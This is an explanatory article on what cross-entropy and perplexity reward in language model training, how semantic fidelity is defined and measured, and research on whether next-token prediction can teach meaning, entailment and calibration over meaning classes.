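# Cross-entropy training, semantic fidelity, and objectives that train for meaning directly

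## What does cross-entropy training reward, and what is semantic fidelity?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build large language models mainly by running them over a large amount of human writing and adjusting them, step by step, to give more probability to the words that actually followed. Each adjustment is based on a score called the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity, a simple transformation of that loss, is the standard measure of how well the finished model predicts text. Both depend on the exact words in the text. Critics argue that a score of this kind rewards copying a text's wording more than keeping its meaning, and they have proposed replacing it with losses that accept synonyms, rewards for closeness of meaning, or methods that train on people's preferences between two answers.

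Whether the critics are right depends on what the loss measures and on what a text must do to "keep the meaning". The loss is easier to define.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common method builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair, so a frequent word ends up as one token and an unusual surname as several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that this method can represent any new word, because it can spell the word from smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary.

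The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a text of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A model that only ever predicts one token at a time therefore assigns a probability to every possible text. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens that occurred:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

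Cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution with a correct one. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in language model training, the correct distribution assigns one to the token that came next and zero to every other token in the vocabulary, so the loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

Take the four-token text "My mother called today", with made-up probabilities:

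| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| My | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| mother | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| called | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| today | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The product of the probabilities is 1/256. The four losses add up to 5.55, and their average, the cross-entropy loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, $e^{1.386}=4$. One can also get it straight from the probability of the text, as the fourth root of 256. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four tokens. (With logarithms to base 2 the loss is 2 bits per token, and $2^2$ is again 4.)

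Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so any change to a model that lowers one lowers the other. "Training on perplexity" and "training on cross-entropy" therefore mean the same thing.

Perplexity goes back to Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with three models much simpler than today's, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because perplexity is an average per token and different vocabularies split text into different tokens.

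### Where the loss is lowest

Let $P$ be the true distribution of human text, meaning the probability with which each possible text turns up, and let $Q$ be the model's distribution. Averaged over texts from $P$, and before any division by length, the loss is the cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use the standard way of splitting it:

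$$H(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first term, $H(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log P(x)]$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable text is. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log (P(x)/Q(x))]$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. The $\log P$ terms cancel in the sum, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]$. Training cannot change $H(P)$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy of the data, and only the true distribution of text reaches it.

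Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write "mother" six times in ten and "mom" four times in ten. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.673, which is the entropy of that choice. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.984. If it gives "mother" a probability of 1, the expected loss is infinite, because "mom" does occur and its predicted probability is 0.

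No real model can match $P$ exactly. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), training then aims at the member of the model family closest to $P$, and which member is closest depends on the measure of closeness. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) describes KL divergence in this direction as heavily penalising a model that fails to cover some kind of text in the data.

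Interpreting the loss in terms of file compression also shows how closely it is tied to exact wording. Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a lossless compressor. Mazor and colleagues give an upper bound of $-\log_2 Q(x)+2$ bits on the length of the code for a text $x$. Decompression has to return the identical string, so the code must specify every choice of wording as well as every choice of content.

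### Base models, fine-tuning and teacher forcing

The first stage of training, on huge collections of mostly web text, produces a base model. This model continues text, and its training did not specifically target answering questions or following instructions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of instructions with good responses and train the model on them. According to Jurafsky and Martin, SFT keeps the same cross-entropy loss, but the reference text, which the model learns to reproduce, is now a chosen answer. The objective changes only in the third stage, which uses preferences between pairs of answers.

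Both cross-entropy stages use teacher forcing. At each position, the model receives the true text up to that point, and the loss scores its prediction of the next true token. If the model had put most of its probability on "father" after "My", training on the example above would still continue from "My mother". *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* points out that the loss requires this, since the formula conditions each probability on the true preceding tokens. When somebody uses the finished model, there is no true text to supply, so the model predicts each new token from its own earlier output.

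### Two quantities with one name

So far, perplexity has measured how well a model predicts held-out text, which people wrote and the model never saw in training. Researchers also report the perplexity of generated text, using a second, frozen model to score what the first one wrote. This score is a measure of the generated text rather than of the model doing the scoring. The two uses are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

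Franca and Tong set them side by side. For a model $R$ on held-out text the log-perplexity per text is $H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$, and $H(P)$ is the same for every model under comparison, so a lower score can only mean a closer fit to the data. For the output of a generator $G$ under a scoring model $R$ it is

$$H(G,R)=H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R).$$

The entropy term is now the generator's entropy, so the generator can lower its score by producing less varied text. The score is lowest when the generator always produces the one text to which the scorer gives the highest probability.

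Franca and Tong demonstrated this problem in practice with an untrained generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency. Its output is always the same and begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". Its perplexity under the scoring model was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a second corpus, a similar generator that used only 64 tokens scored 29.4, far below the 56.9 for real text.

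*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) argued that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, which was 12.38 in its tests. Text with lower perplexity tended to be less varied and get stuck in repetition. The claim that "low perplexity means good text" is therefore wrong for generated text. The claim is more plausible for a model's perplexity on held-out text, where it has to be settled by experiment.

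### Fidelity to a source, a reference text or the facts

Semantic fidelity is the degree to which an output keeps the meaning it should keep. "Should" is ambiguous here, because there are at least three things an output might have to agree with.

Semantic fidelity can be judged against a source, such as the article that a summary condenses. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a strict version of this standard in its instructions for a model that judges summaries. A sentence counts as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, though stylistic paraphrase is acceptable. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) uses "semantic fidelity" in the same sense, for how well a web page made from a research paper preserves what the paper says.

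An output may also have to agree with a reference text. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025), a benchmark of machine-written introductions to research papers, scores agreement with the source and the reference separately. It measures "faithfulness" against the paper's title and abstract, and "consistency" against the published, human-written introduction. An output may also have to be factually correct, regardless of what the source or reference says.

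An invented example pulls them apart. A news item reads: "The city library has opened an exhibition in honour of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened to traffic in 1923." The bridge in fact opened in 1932. An editor's summary, the reference text, reads: "A new exhibition celebrates the Sydney Harbour Bridge." Consider three possible outputs:

- "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923" is faithful to the source and false, and it misses the point of the reference.
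- "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" is true, contradicts the source, and misses the point of the reference just as badly.
- "The city library has just opened a show honouring the bridge" is faithful to the source and keeps the gist of the reference in mostly different words.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls content that is correct but absent from the source a "factual hallucination", and allows that it may improve a summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined systems that wrote one-sentence summaries. More than 70% of the summaries distorted the source or added to it, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. Those systems are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the distinction between true and false additions still holds.

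### Meaning classes

The library sentence and the editor's summary differ in surface form, their exact wording, while saying much the same. A meaning class makes the idea precise: it is a set of different wordings that say the same thing in a given context. Its probability, given a context $x$, is the sum over its members:

$$p(M\mid x)=\sum_{y\in M}p(y\mid x).$$

In the earlier example, "My mother called today", the model might give 1/8 to "called", 1/16 to "phoned" and 1/16 to "rang" after "My mother". Taken as one class, the three words have a probability of 1/4. The loss on "called" is 3 bits, of which 2 are for the class and 1 is for picking "called" within it. Cross-entropy counts all 3 bits, while a loss based only on meaning would count just the 2 for the class.

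In practice, adding up the probabilities of single tokens only approximates the probability of a meaning, because some of the probability on "called" belongs to continuations like "called him a liar", where "phoned" would not fit. Whole sentences have too many possible wordings to list. The probability of a meaning is still a useful concept, and not only to critics of cross-entropy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence over classes of equivalent answers, and requires that the estimate stay the same when one equivalent wording replaces another. The probability of a class meets this requirement by construction, whereas the probability of a single wording generally does not.

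### How researchers measure meaning

Word overlap is the oldest approach. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) defines two such metrics, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE computes how much of the reference the output covers. Both may penalise a valid paraphrase. In the library example, the sentences with the dates 1923 and 1932 share the same four of the reference's eight words, and the paraphrase shares three. The simplest form of ROUGE therefore ranks the paraphrase last and gives the sentences with the true and false dates the same score.

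Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. A trained encoder maps each sentence to a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. BERTScore does the same token by token. These scores tolerate rewording much better than word matching does. But *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), which covers several media, warns that embedding scores can miss attributes, relations and the order of events. They could also miss a swapped date, for example.

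Entailment models test for a narrower relation, whether one text follows from another. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes SummaC as testing whether each sentence of the output follows from passages of the source. In the 2020 work on summaries, entailment scores tracked human judgments of faithfulness and factuality more closely than ROUGE or BERTScore did.

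The remaining option is to ask a person or another language model to judge the output. Their judgments come closest to measuring semantic fidelity itself, but according to the multimodal survey, they depend on the question, the instructions and what the judge is given to compare the output with.

### The criticism

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Tokens* that next-token prediction biases models toward surface form, because it rewards matching a string rather than grasping the idea behind it. For example, if the text has "mother" and the model favors "mom", the loss counts this as an error even though the meaning is the same. They argue that the loss also penalizes valid paraphrases, abstractions, and sound reasoning that takes a different route from the reference.

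*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example "this sticker can be placed here". "Positioned", "attached" and "put" would also fit, but training treats them as mutually exclusive targets. A model computes its probabilities from one raw score per token. The gradient of the loss pushes up the score of the token that occurred and pushes down every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. When the text has "placed", the training step therefore pushes down harder on "put" and "attached" than on "banana", because the model gave them higher probabilities.

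Both papers say that people think in concepts that many words can express, and both propose training models on sets of interchangeable words. Zhang and colleagues approximate a concept by a set of contextual synonyms, which is close to a meaning class. Iyer and colleagues use broader concepts, which can also include more general terms, so "father" may count as "parent". Their examples of synonyms for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie".

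## Can predicting text teach a model what the text means?

A stronger version of the complaint that cross-entropy favours surface form is that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning at all, however much text it sees. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for this in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Those intents concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened. A training corpus contains only the expressions, so in their view it lacks the information needed to connect them to intents.

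In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from the statistics of the messages alone. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, because pleasantries depend little on the state of the islands. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it may have noticed that the words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B used to send in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail at this point, because useful advice depends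 on connecting words with actual sticks and bears.

They also asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They expected that no pure language model would be able to do simple arithmetic. But within a year, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of their prompts to GPT-3 and got correct arithmetic and, after some work on the prompt, reasonable advice about bears, as Julian Michael reported in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020).

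Michael thinks this misses the point of the octopus thought experiment, which is meant to illustrate what is missing from the training data, not to serve as a pass-or-fail test. But on that reading, the remaining claim is only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained on form. Since the claim doesn't specify which test, no particular success can count against it.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, the relation between text and the world. Knowing that buying a car implies buying a vehicle requires the first, while picking out a car in the street requires the second. Bender and Koller's argument is strongest for referential semantics. Fidelity to a source or a reference text, however, is largely inferential, because the output should follow from the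 source or say the same as the reference. A model therefore needs to learn entailment and equivalence, and researchers can use proofs and experiments to study whether text alone can teach them.

### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller allowed one exception, for code on the internet that includes unit tests. These are short programs that assert what another piece of code should output, so a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial access to what the code does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much meaning a learner could acquire from assertions. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, just as speakers mostly say what they believe. The proofs assume something much stronger, an oracle that tells the learner, without error, whether two expressions have the same value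 in a given context.

In some languages, a learner can represent meaning if it can check whether two expressions are equivalent. This works when a language is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. For each expression, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, check whether each one is equivalent to the expression, and store the position of the first that is. Two expressions then have the same stored number exactly when they have the same value.

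The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages made of short Python programs that print whether a number $n$ is less than a constant $M$. The value of $M$ differs from language to language, and in one of them it is infinite. To represent the comparison correctly, a learner must determine whether it is always true. The learner can try $n=10$, then a thousand, then a million, and get "true" each time, but after any finite number of queries, $M$ could still be one more than the largest number tried. Therefore, no algorithm can build representations that are right for every language in the family and every context.

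This is an impossibility result, but a narrow one. If $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find $M$ by binary search, using a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the limit. The definition also requires the learner to make no mistakes in any context, a standard that human speakers would fail too. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, although they expect it to be, if anything, harder than code.

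In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models learn meaning better when an expression's value doesn't depend on its context. They generated 819 million sequences of the form a=b, where a and b are formulas of propositional logic with the same truth value, and trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to predict them token by token. No sequence directly stated that a formula was true or false. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to judge whether two unseen formulas were equivalent. The classifier was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it used representations from an untrained model. When they changed the language so that an expression's value depended on the formula around it, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

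The choice of training text made an even larger difference. When the model was trained only on the a=b sequences, the classifier stayed at chance. Adding a=a and b=b raised accuracy to 92.7%, and also adding b=a raised it to 98.8%. These results suggest that next-token prediction can teach equivalence, but only if the text contains the right evidence.

In natural language, meaning often depends on context. For example, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, but swapping them can turn a true sentence about what Lois Lane believes into a false one. Wu and colleagues found no good representation of this phenomenon in the largest GPT-2 and BERT models, which are now several generations old.

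### Reading entailment off the probabilities

Ordinary prose contains few explicit equations, but it still provides evidence about meaning, because what people say next depends on what they have already said. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "I have two cats". The speaker is unlikely to go on with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts this, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but could naturally go on with "One is orange".

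Two years earlier, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, had turned this observation into a theorem. An ideal model, for them, is one that matches the true distribution of text perfectly, which is also where the cross-entropy loss is lowest. Their simplest case assumes "uniformly truthful" speakers, who pick each sentence at random from everything they believe. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

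$$p(xy)=p(xx).$$

The proof assumes that anyone who says $x$ believes it. If $x$ entails $y$, they also believe $y$ and are exactly as likely to say $y$ next as to repeat $x$, so $p(xy) = p(xx)$. If $x$ does not entail $y$, some speakers believe $x$ without believing $y$. They may repeat $x$ but will never continue with $y$, so $p(xy)$ is smaller than $p(xx)$.

Nobody talks like this, of course. The more serious version uses "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a text tells the listener against the effort of producing it:

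$$p(z\mid w)\propto \exp\big(\alpha I(z;w)-c(z)\big).$$

Here $z$ is the text, $w$ is what the speaker believes about the world, $I$ is the information that $z$ gives the listener about $w$, $c$ is a cost such as length, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\$$ for the end of the text, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

If $x$ entails $y$, saying $y$ after $x$ gives the listener no new information, so only the effort of saying $y$ determines how likely it is compared with stopping. Repeating $y$ also adds no information and takes the same effort, so the ratio of the probability of $y$ to that of stopping is the same both times. The argument depends on the listener taking in everything the first time, so that repetition never serves a purpose.

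The test also depends on having the exact probabilities. To estimate them well enough by counting sentences in a corpus, you would need about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences you would need about $10^{17}$, ten million times as many. Unlike counting, a neural model can generalise, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that a low perplexity would help. The test needs $p(yy)$, the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Such texts are so rare that a model can get their probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

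In the 2024 work, Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences in four standard entailment datasets, they computed the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand ratio. In theory, this score should be near zero for entailed sentences and higher for the others. Instead, entailed sentences got higher scores than the others. With its sign reversed, the score identified entailed sentences well above chance, though far from perfectly, and it was more accurate for models that predicted held-out text better. Its accuracy also rose during training in one model that they tracked.

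The reversal is stronger evidence against the assumptions about speakers than against the models. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, encyclopedia articles and reviews, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 sentences. Real writers repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. For sentences whose logic depends on "and" and "or", however, the original test did better than the reversed one.

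It is harder to judge how much of the signal comes from entailment itself, because an entailed sentence often shares words with the one that entails it, and shared words alone can raise the probability a model assigns to the entailed sentence. Still, the link with predictive quality is what one would expect if learning to predict text includes learning some of its semantics.

### From shared contexts to categories

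Søgaard argues that language models don't have enough memory to lower their loss by memorising alone, which in principle would teach them nothing general. A reader who knows Shakespeare's sonnets by heart can complete the line "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____" with "viewest". Other readers have to guess, and guessing well takes some idea of what the text is about. Language models can store only a small fraction of their training data, so they have to predict most of it the way those other readers do.

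That argument explains why a grasp of content would be useful to a predictor, but it doesn't show that training will produce it. Søgaard himself gives a counterexample in which two models both complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door", one because slamming goes with doors and the other because "Benny" went with "door" in its training data. His evidence that models go beyond such accidental associations comes from translation. Researchers have matched up the word vectors of two languages, learned from separate texts, well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any example translations. He argues that this should not work if the vectors reflected only each language's own patterns of words. Bender and Koller had conceded that highly accurate translation from such training would seem to contradict them, but they left open the reply that good translation may not require understanding.

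Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, traced how the loss itself could produce such structure. They set up a table with a row for each word and a column for each context in the training data, and enter 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it never does. Then they subtract each column's average. Take four words and three contexts of the form "The organism that … is". If cats and trout hunt, apples and tulips grow roots, and only trout live in water, the result is:

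| | hunts | grows roots | lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| trout | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| apple | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| tulip | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into separate patterns and gives each a strength. The stronger pattern here, at 1.52, separates cat and trout from apple and tulip. The weaker one, at 0.66, separates cat from trout and leaves the plants close to zero. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that the vectors of a well-trained model line up with these patterns, although training never constructs the table. Apple and tulip have identical rows, so they would end up with the same vector.

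The model should also learn broad distinctions first. In a simplified setting, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so this model would learn plants versus animals about 2.3 times as fast as cat versus trout. A small transformer trained on sentences of this type separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer classes such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th. On richer text, people could rarely interpret single patterns, but combinations of five to seven picked out past-tense verbs, names, months or numbers. The mathematics has gaps, because the timing result uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the analysis assumes vectors with at least one dimension per word in the vocabulary, while real models have fewer.

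Even so, it answers part of the complaint that training treats "placed", "put" and "attached" as mutually exclusive. A single update does treat them that way, but over a whole corpus the three words appear in many of the same contexts, and words with similar rows get similar vectors. However, words can share contexts without sharing a meaning. "Hot" and "cold" share most of their contexts, and so did the words for coconuts and mangos in the octopus example.

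### Calibration over meanings

Similar vectors are indirect evidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines the probabilities that models give to whole answers. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A "collapsing function" sorts every possible answer into a class. When it groups answers by meaning, these three replies share a class, and the model's semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely meaning class. A model is semantically calibrated if that class is correct for 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

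A base model can be expected to be calibrated in this sense even though nothing in the training data marks which answers mean the same. The loss on a whole answer splits, as the loss on "called" did, into a part for the meaning class and a part for the wording within it. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore already includes a loss on meaning classes, and a model that gets their probabilities wrong has a higher loss than necessary.

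Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60%. Multiplying the probability of every answer in its top class by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers its confidence to 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings within each class don't change. The expected loss from the choice between the top class and the rest falls from 0.696 to 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider all adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the top class as a whole, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it. A model is "locally loss-optimal" if none of these adjustments would reduce its expected loss. They show that, for any model and any way of grouping answers, the model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

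That real training achieves this is a conjecture with partial support. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model, trained on a huge corpus, has no *easy* improvements left to make. But some adjustments are hard for a model that writes one token at a time. To make all Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before there is any answer to classify. This requires an estimate of how likely its answer is to end up in the Paris class. The researchers prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the model is enough to make the adjustment. They derive the testable condition that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed across classes, even if it can't identify the correct class.

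The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Two datasets contained mathematics problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2), and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the deliberately difficult SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model first writes out intermediate steps. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by content, using text matching for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest.

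Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. Answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on the content of an answer. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

Models further trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The theory covers only training with cross-entropy, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the training objective is the cause. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains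 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The result therefore implies less about everyday chatbots, which have usually had this later kind of training.

Even base models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they used chain-of-thought reasoning. They were unexpectedly underconfident on GSM8K, where the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct but had only a weak plurality. According to the theory, this happens because a model that has to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer beforehand. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. When the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

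Calibration is a much weaker property than accuracy. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 30% on every question, and is right on 30% of them, is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. Among base models that answered directly, the researchers found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Readers also cannot tell how confident the model is from a single answer, because measuring its confidence takes many samples. The prediction covers only questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

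## How can token likelihood and meaning come apart?

A base model can give well-calibrated probabilities to meanings and still write text that is false or incoherent. A perfect predictor, which matches the true distribution of text $P$, also gives every meaning class its true probability. False or incoherent output has one of four sources. The corpus contains falsehoods that people wrote. The training data may be too limited to determine $P$. The objective may barely penalize a departure from $P$ that ruins the meaning. Finally, decoding, the procedure that picks an output from the model's probabilities, can pick a bad one.

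### A reward for one wording

Reinforcement learning offers a way to see what cross-entropy pays for. In its simplest form, the model samples a token $a$ with probability $p(a\mid x)$ and receives a reward $r(a)$, and training follows the "policy gradient", the average of $r(a)\nabla\log p(a\mid x)$ over sampled tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derive the cross-entropy gradient in the same form. If the text has token $w$ after context $x$, then

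$$\nabla\log p(w\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid x)}=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=w]}{p(a\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(a\mid x).$$

The first step is the derivative of a logarithm. The second writes the same quantity as a sum over the vocabulary, in which only the term for $w$ is nonzero. The fraction in the middle is the reward, which is held constant during the update. It equals $1/p(w\mid x)$ for the exact reference token and zero for every other token. If the reference token is "placed", then "put" and "eaten" both get zero reward. Neither gets an explicit penalty, but both lose probability when "placed" gains it.

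Suppose two models complete "this sticker can be ____ here". Model A gives "placed" a probability of 0.30, "put" 0.25 and "attached" 0.20. Model B gives "placed" 0.40, "put" and "attached" 0.05 each, and "eaten" 0.40. Model A assigns a total of 0.75 to sensible words, and model B only 0.50. Yet if the reference is "placed", model B has the lower loss, 0.92 compared with 1.20.

The ranking reverses once the references vary enough. If people write "placed" 40% of the time, "put" 33% and "attached" 27%, the expected loss is about 1.37 for A and 2.16 for B. If "put" and "attached" keep the same ratio to each other, A has the lower expected loss once about 16% of the references use either word.

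The penalty on paraphrase therefore matters most when each context has few references. With a single reference drawn from those proportions, B beats A 40% of the time. With two references this falls to 16%, and with three to about 6%. A single reference makes the comparison noisy but doesn't bias it, since A still has the lower expected loss. In a huge training corpus, few long contexts repeat, but a model can pool what it learns from similar ones, so much of the noise averages out. When it is fine-tuned on a few hundred examples with one answer each, it has far less to pool. The problem comes mainly from finite data, and losses that credit synonyms are meant to compensate for the missing references.

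Wu, Wang and colleagues tested whether leaving more probability on alternatives to the reference token helps, by changing the reward while training models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. A small reward for the 100 highest-ranked tokens other than the reference made little difference on reasoning tasks and had mixed effects on knowledge tasks. Concentrating more probability on the reference token worked better than standard cross-entropy. The experiment didn't test the effect of rewarding only synonyms, because the highest-ranked tokens can include words with a different meaning, such as "eaten", as well as synonyms, such as "put".

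The zero reward has another consequence, which would remain even with more references for the same context. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the likelihood of a text as a conjunction of statements that each token fits in its position. Training on "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" makes "alcohol" more likely after that beginning. It does not directly train the model to make "alcohol" less likely after "When driving, it is safe to drink", or to treat a paraphrase of the sentence the same way. The model has to learn such relations between contexts indirectly.

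Token likelihoods sometimes reflect negation correctly. SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters, gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 without the "not". However, Richardson and colleagues found systematic failures in base models' handling of negation and consistency, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some constraints. They also suggest why cross-entropy works as well as it does. If each of $n$ predictions could be right or wrong, only one of the $2^n$ combinations has them all right, so requiring that combination carries $n$ bits of information. A rule that two predictions must agree allows two of the four combinations, so it carries only one bit.

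### One word in a hundred

A text's meaning may depend on only a few words, but perplexity averages over every token. Suppose the meaning of a 100-token answer depends on one "not", as in "do not take these tablets with alcohol". A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.11. If the probability of "not" drops to 0.1 and nothing else changes, perplexity rises only to 1.14. Lowering the other 99 tokens from 0.90 to 0.88 instead would raise perplexity by about the same amount, though those lower probabilities could reflect only uncertainty about style.

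In training, the averaging does less harm than this suggests. The push on a reference token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability, so "not" gets a push nine times as strong as any other token in the answer. But a comma with a probability of 0.1 would get the same push. This is a fault of the objective, which weights a token by how unexpected it is, regardless of its importance to the meaning.

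Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can make an error's effect on log-perplexity vanish as texts get longer. Their result concerns the task of copying a string of zeros and ones, and it covers a wide class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model copies pieces of any length from an endless string with certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer.

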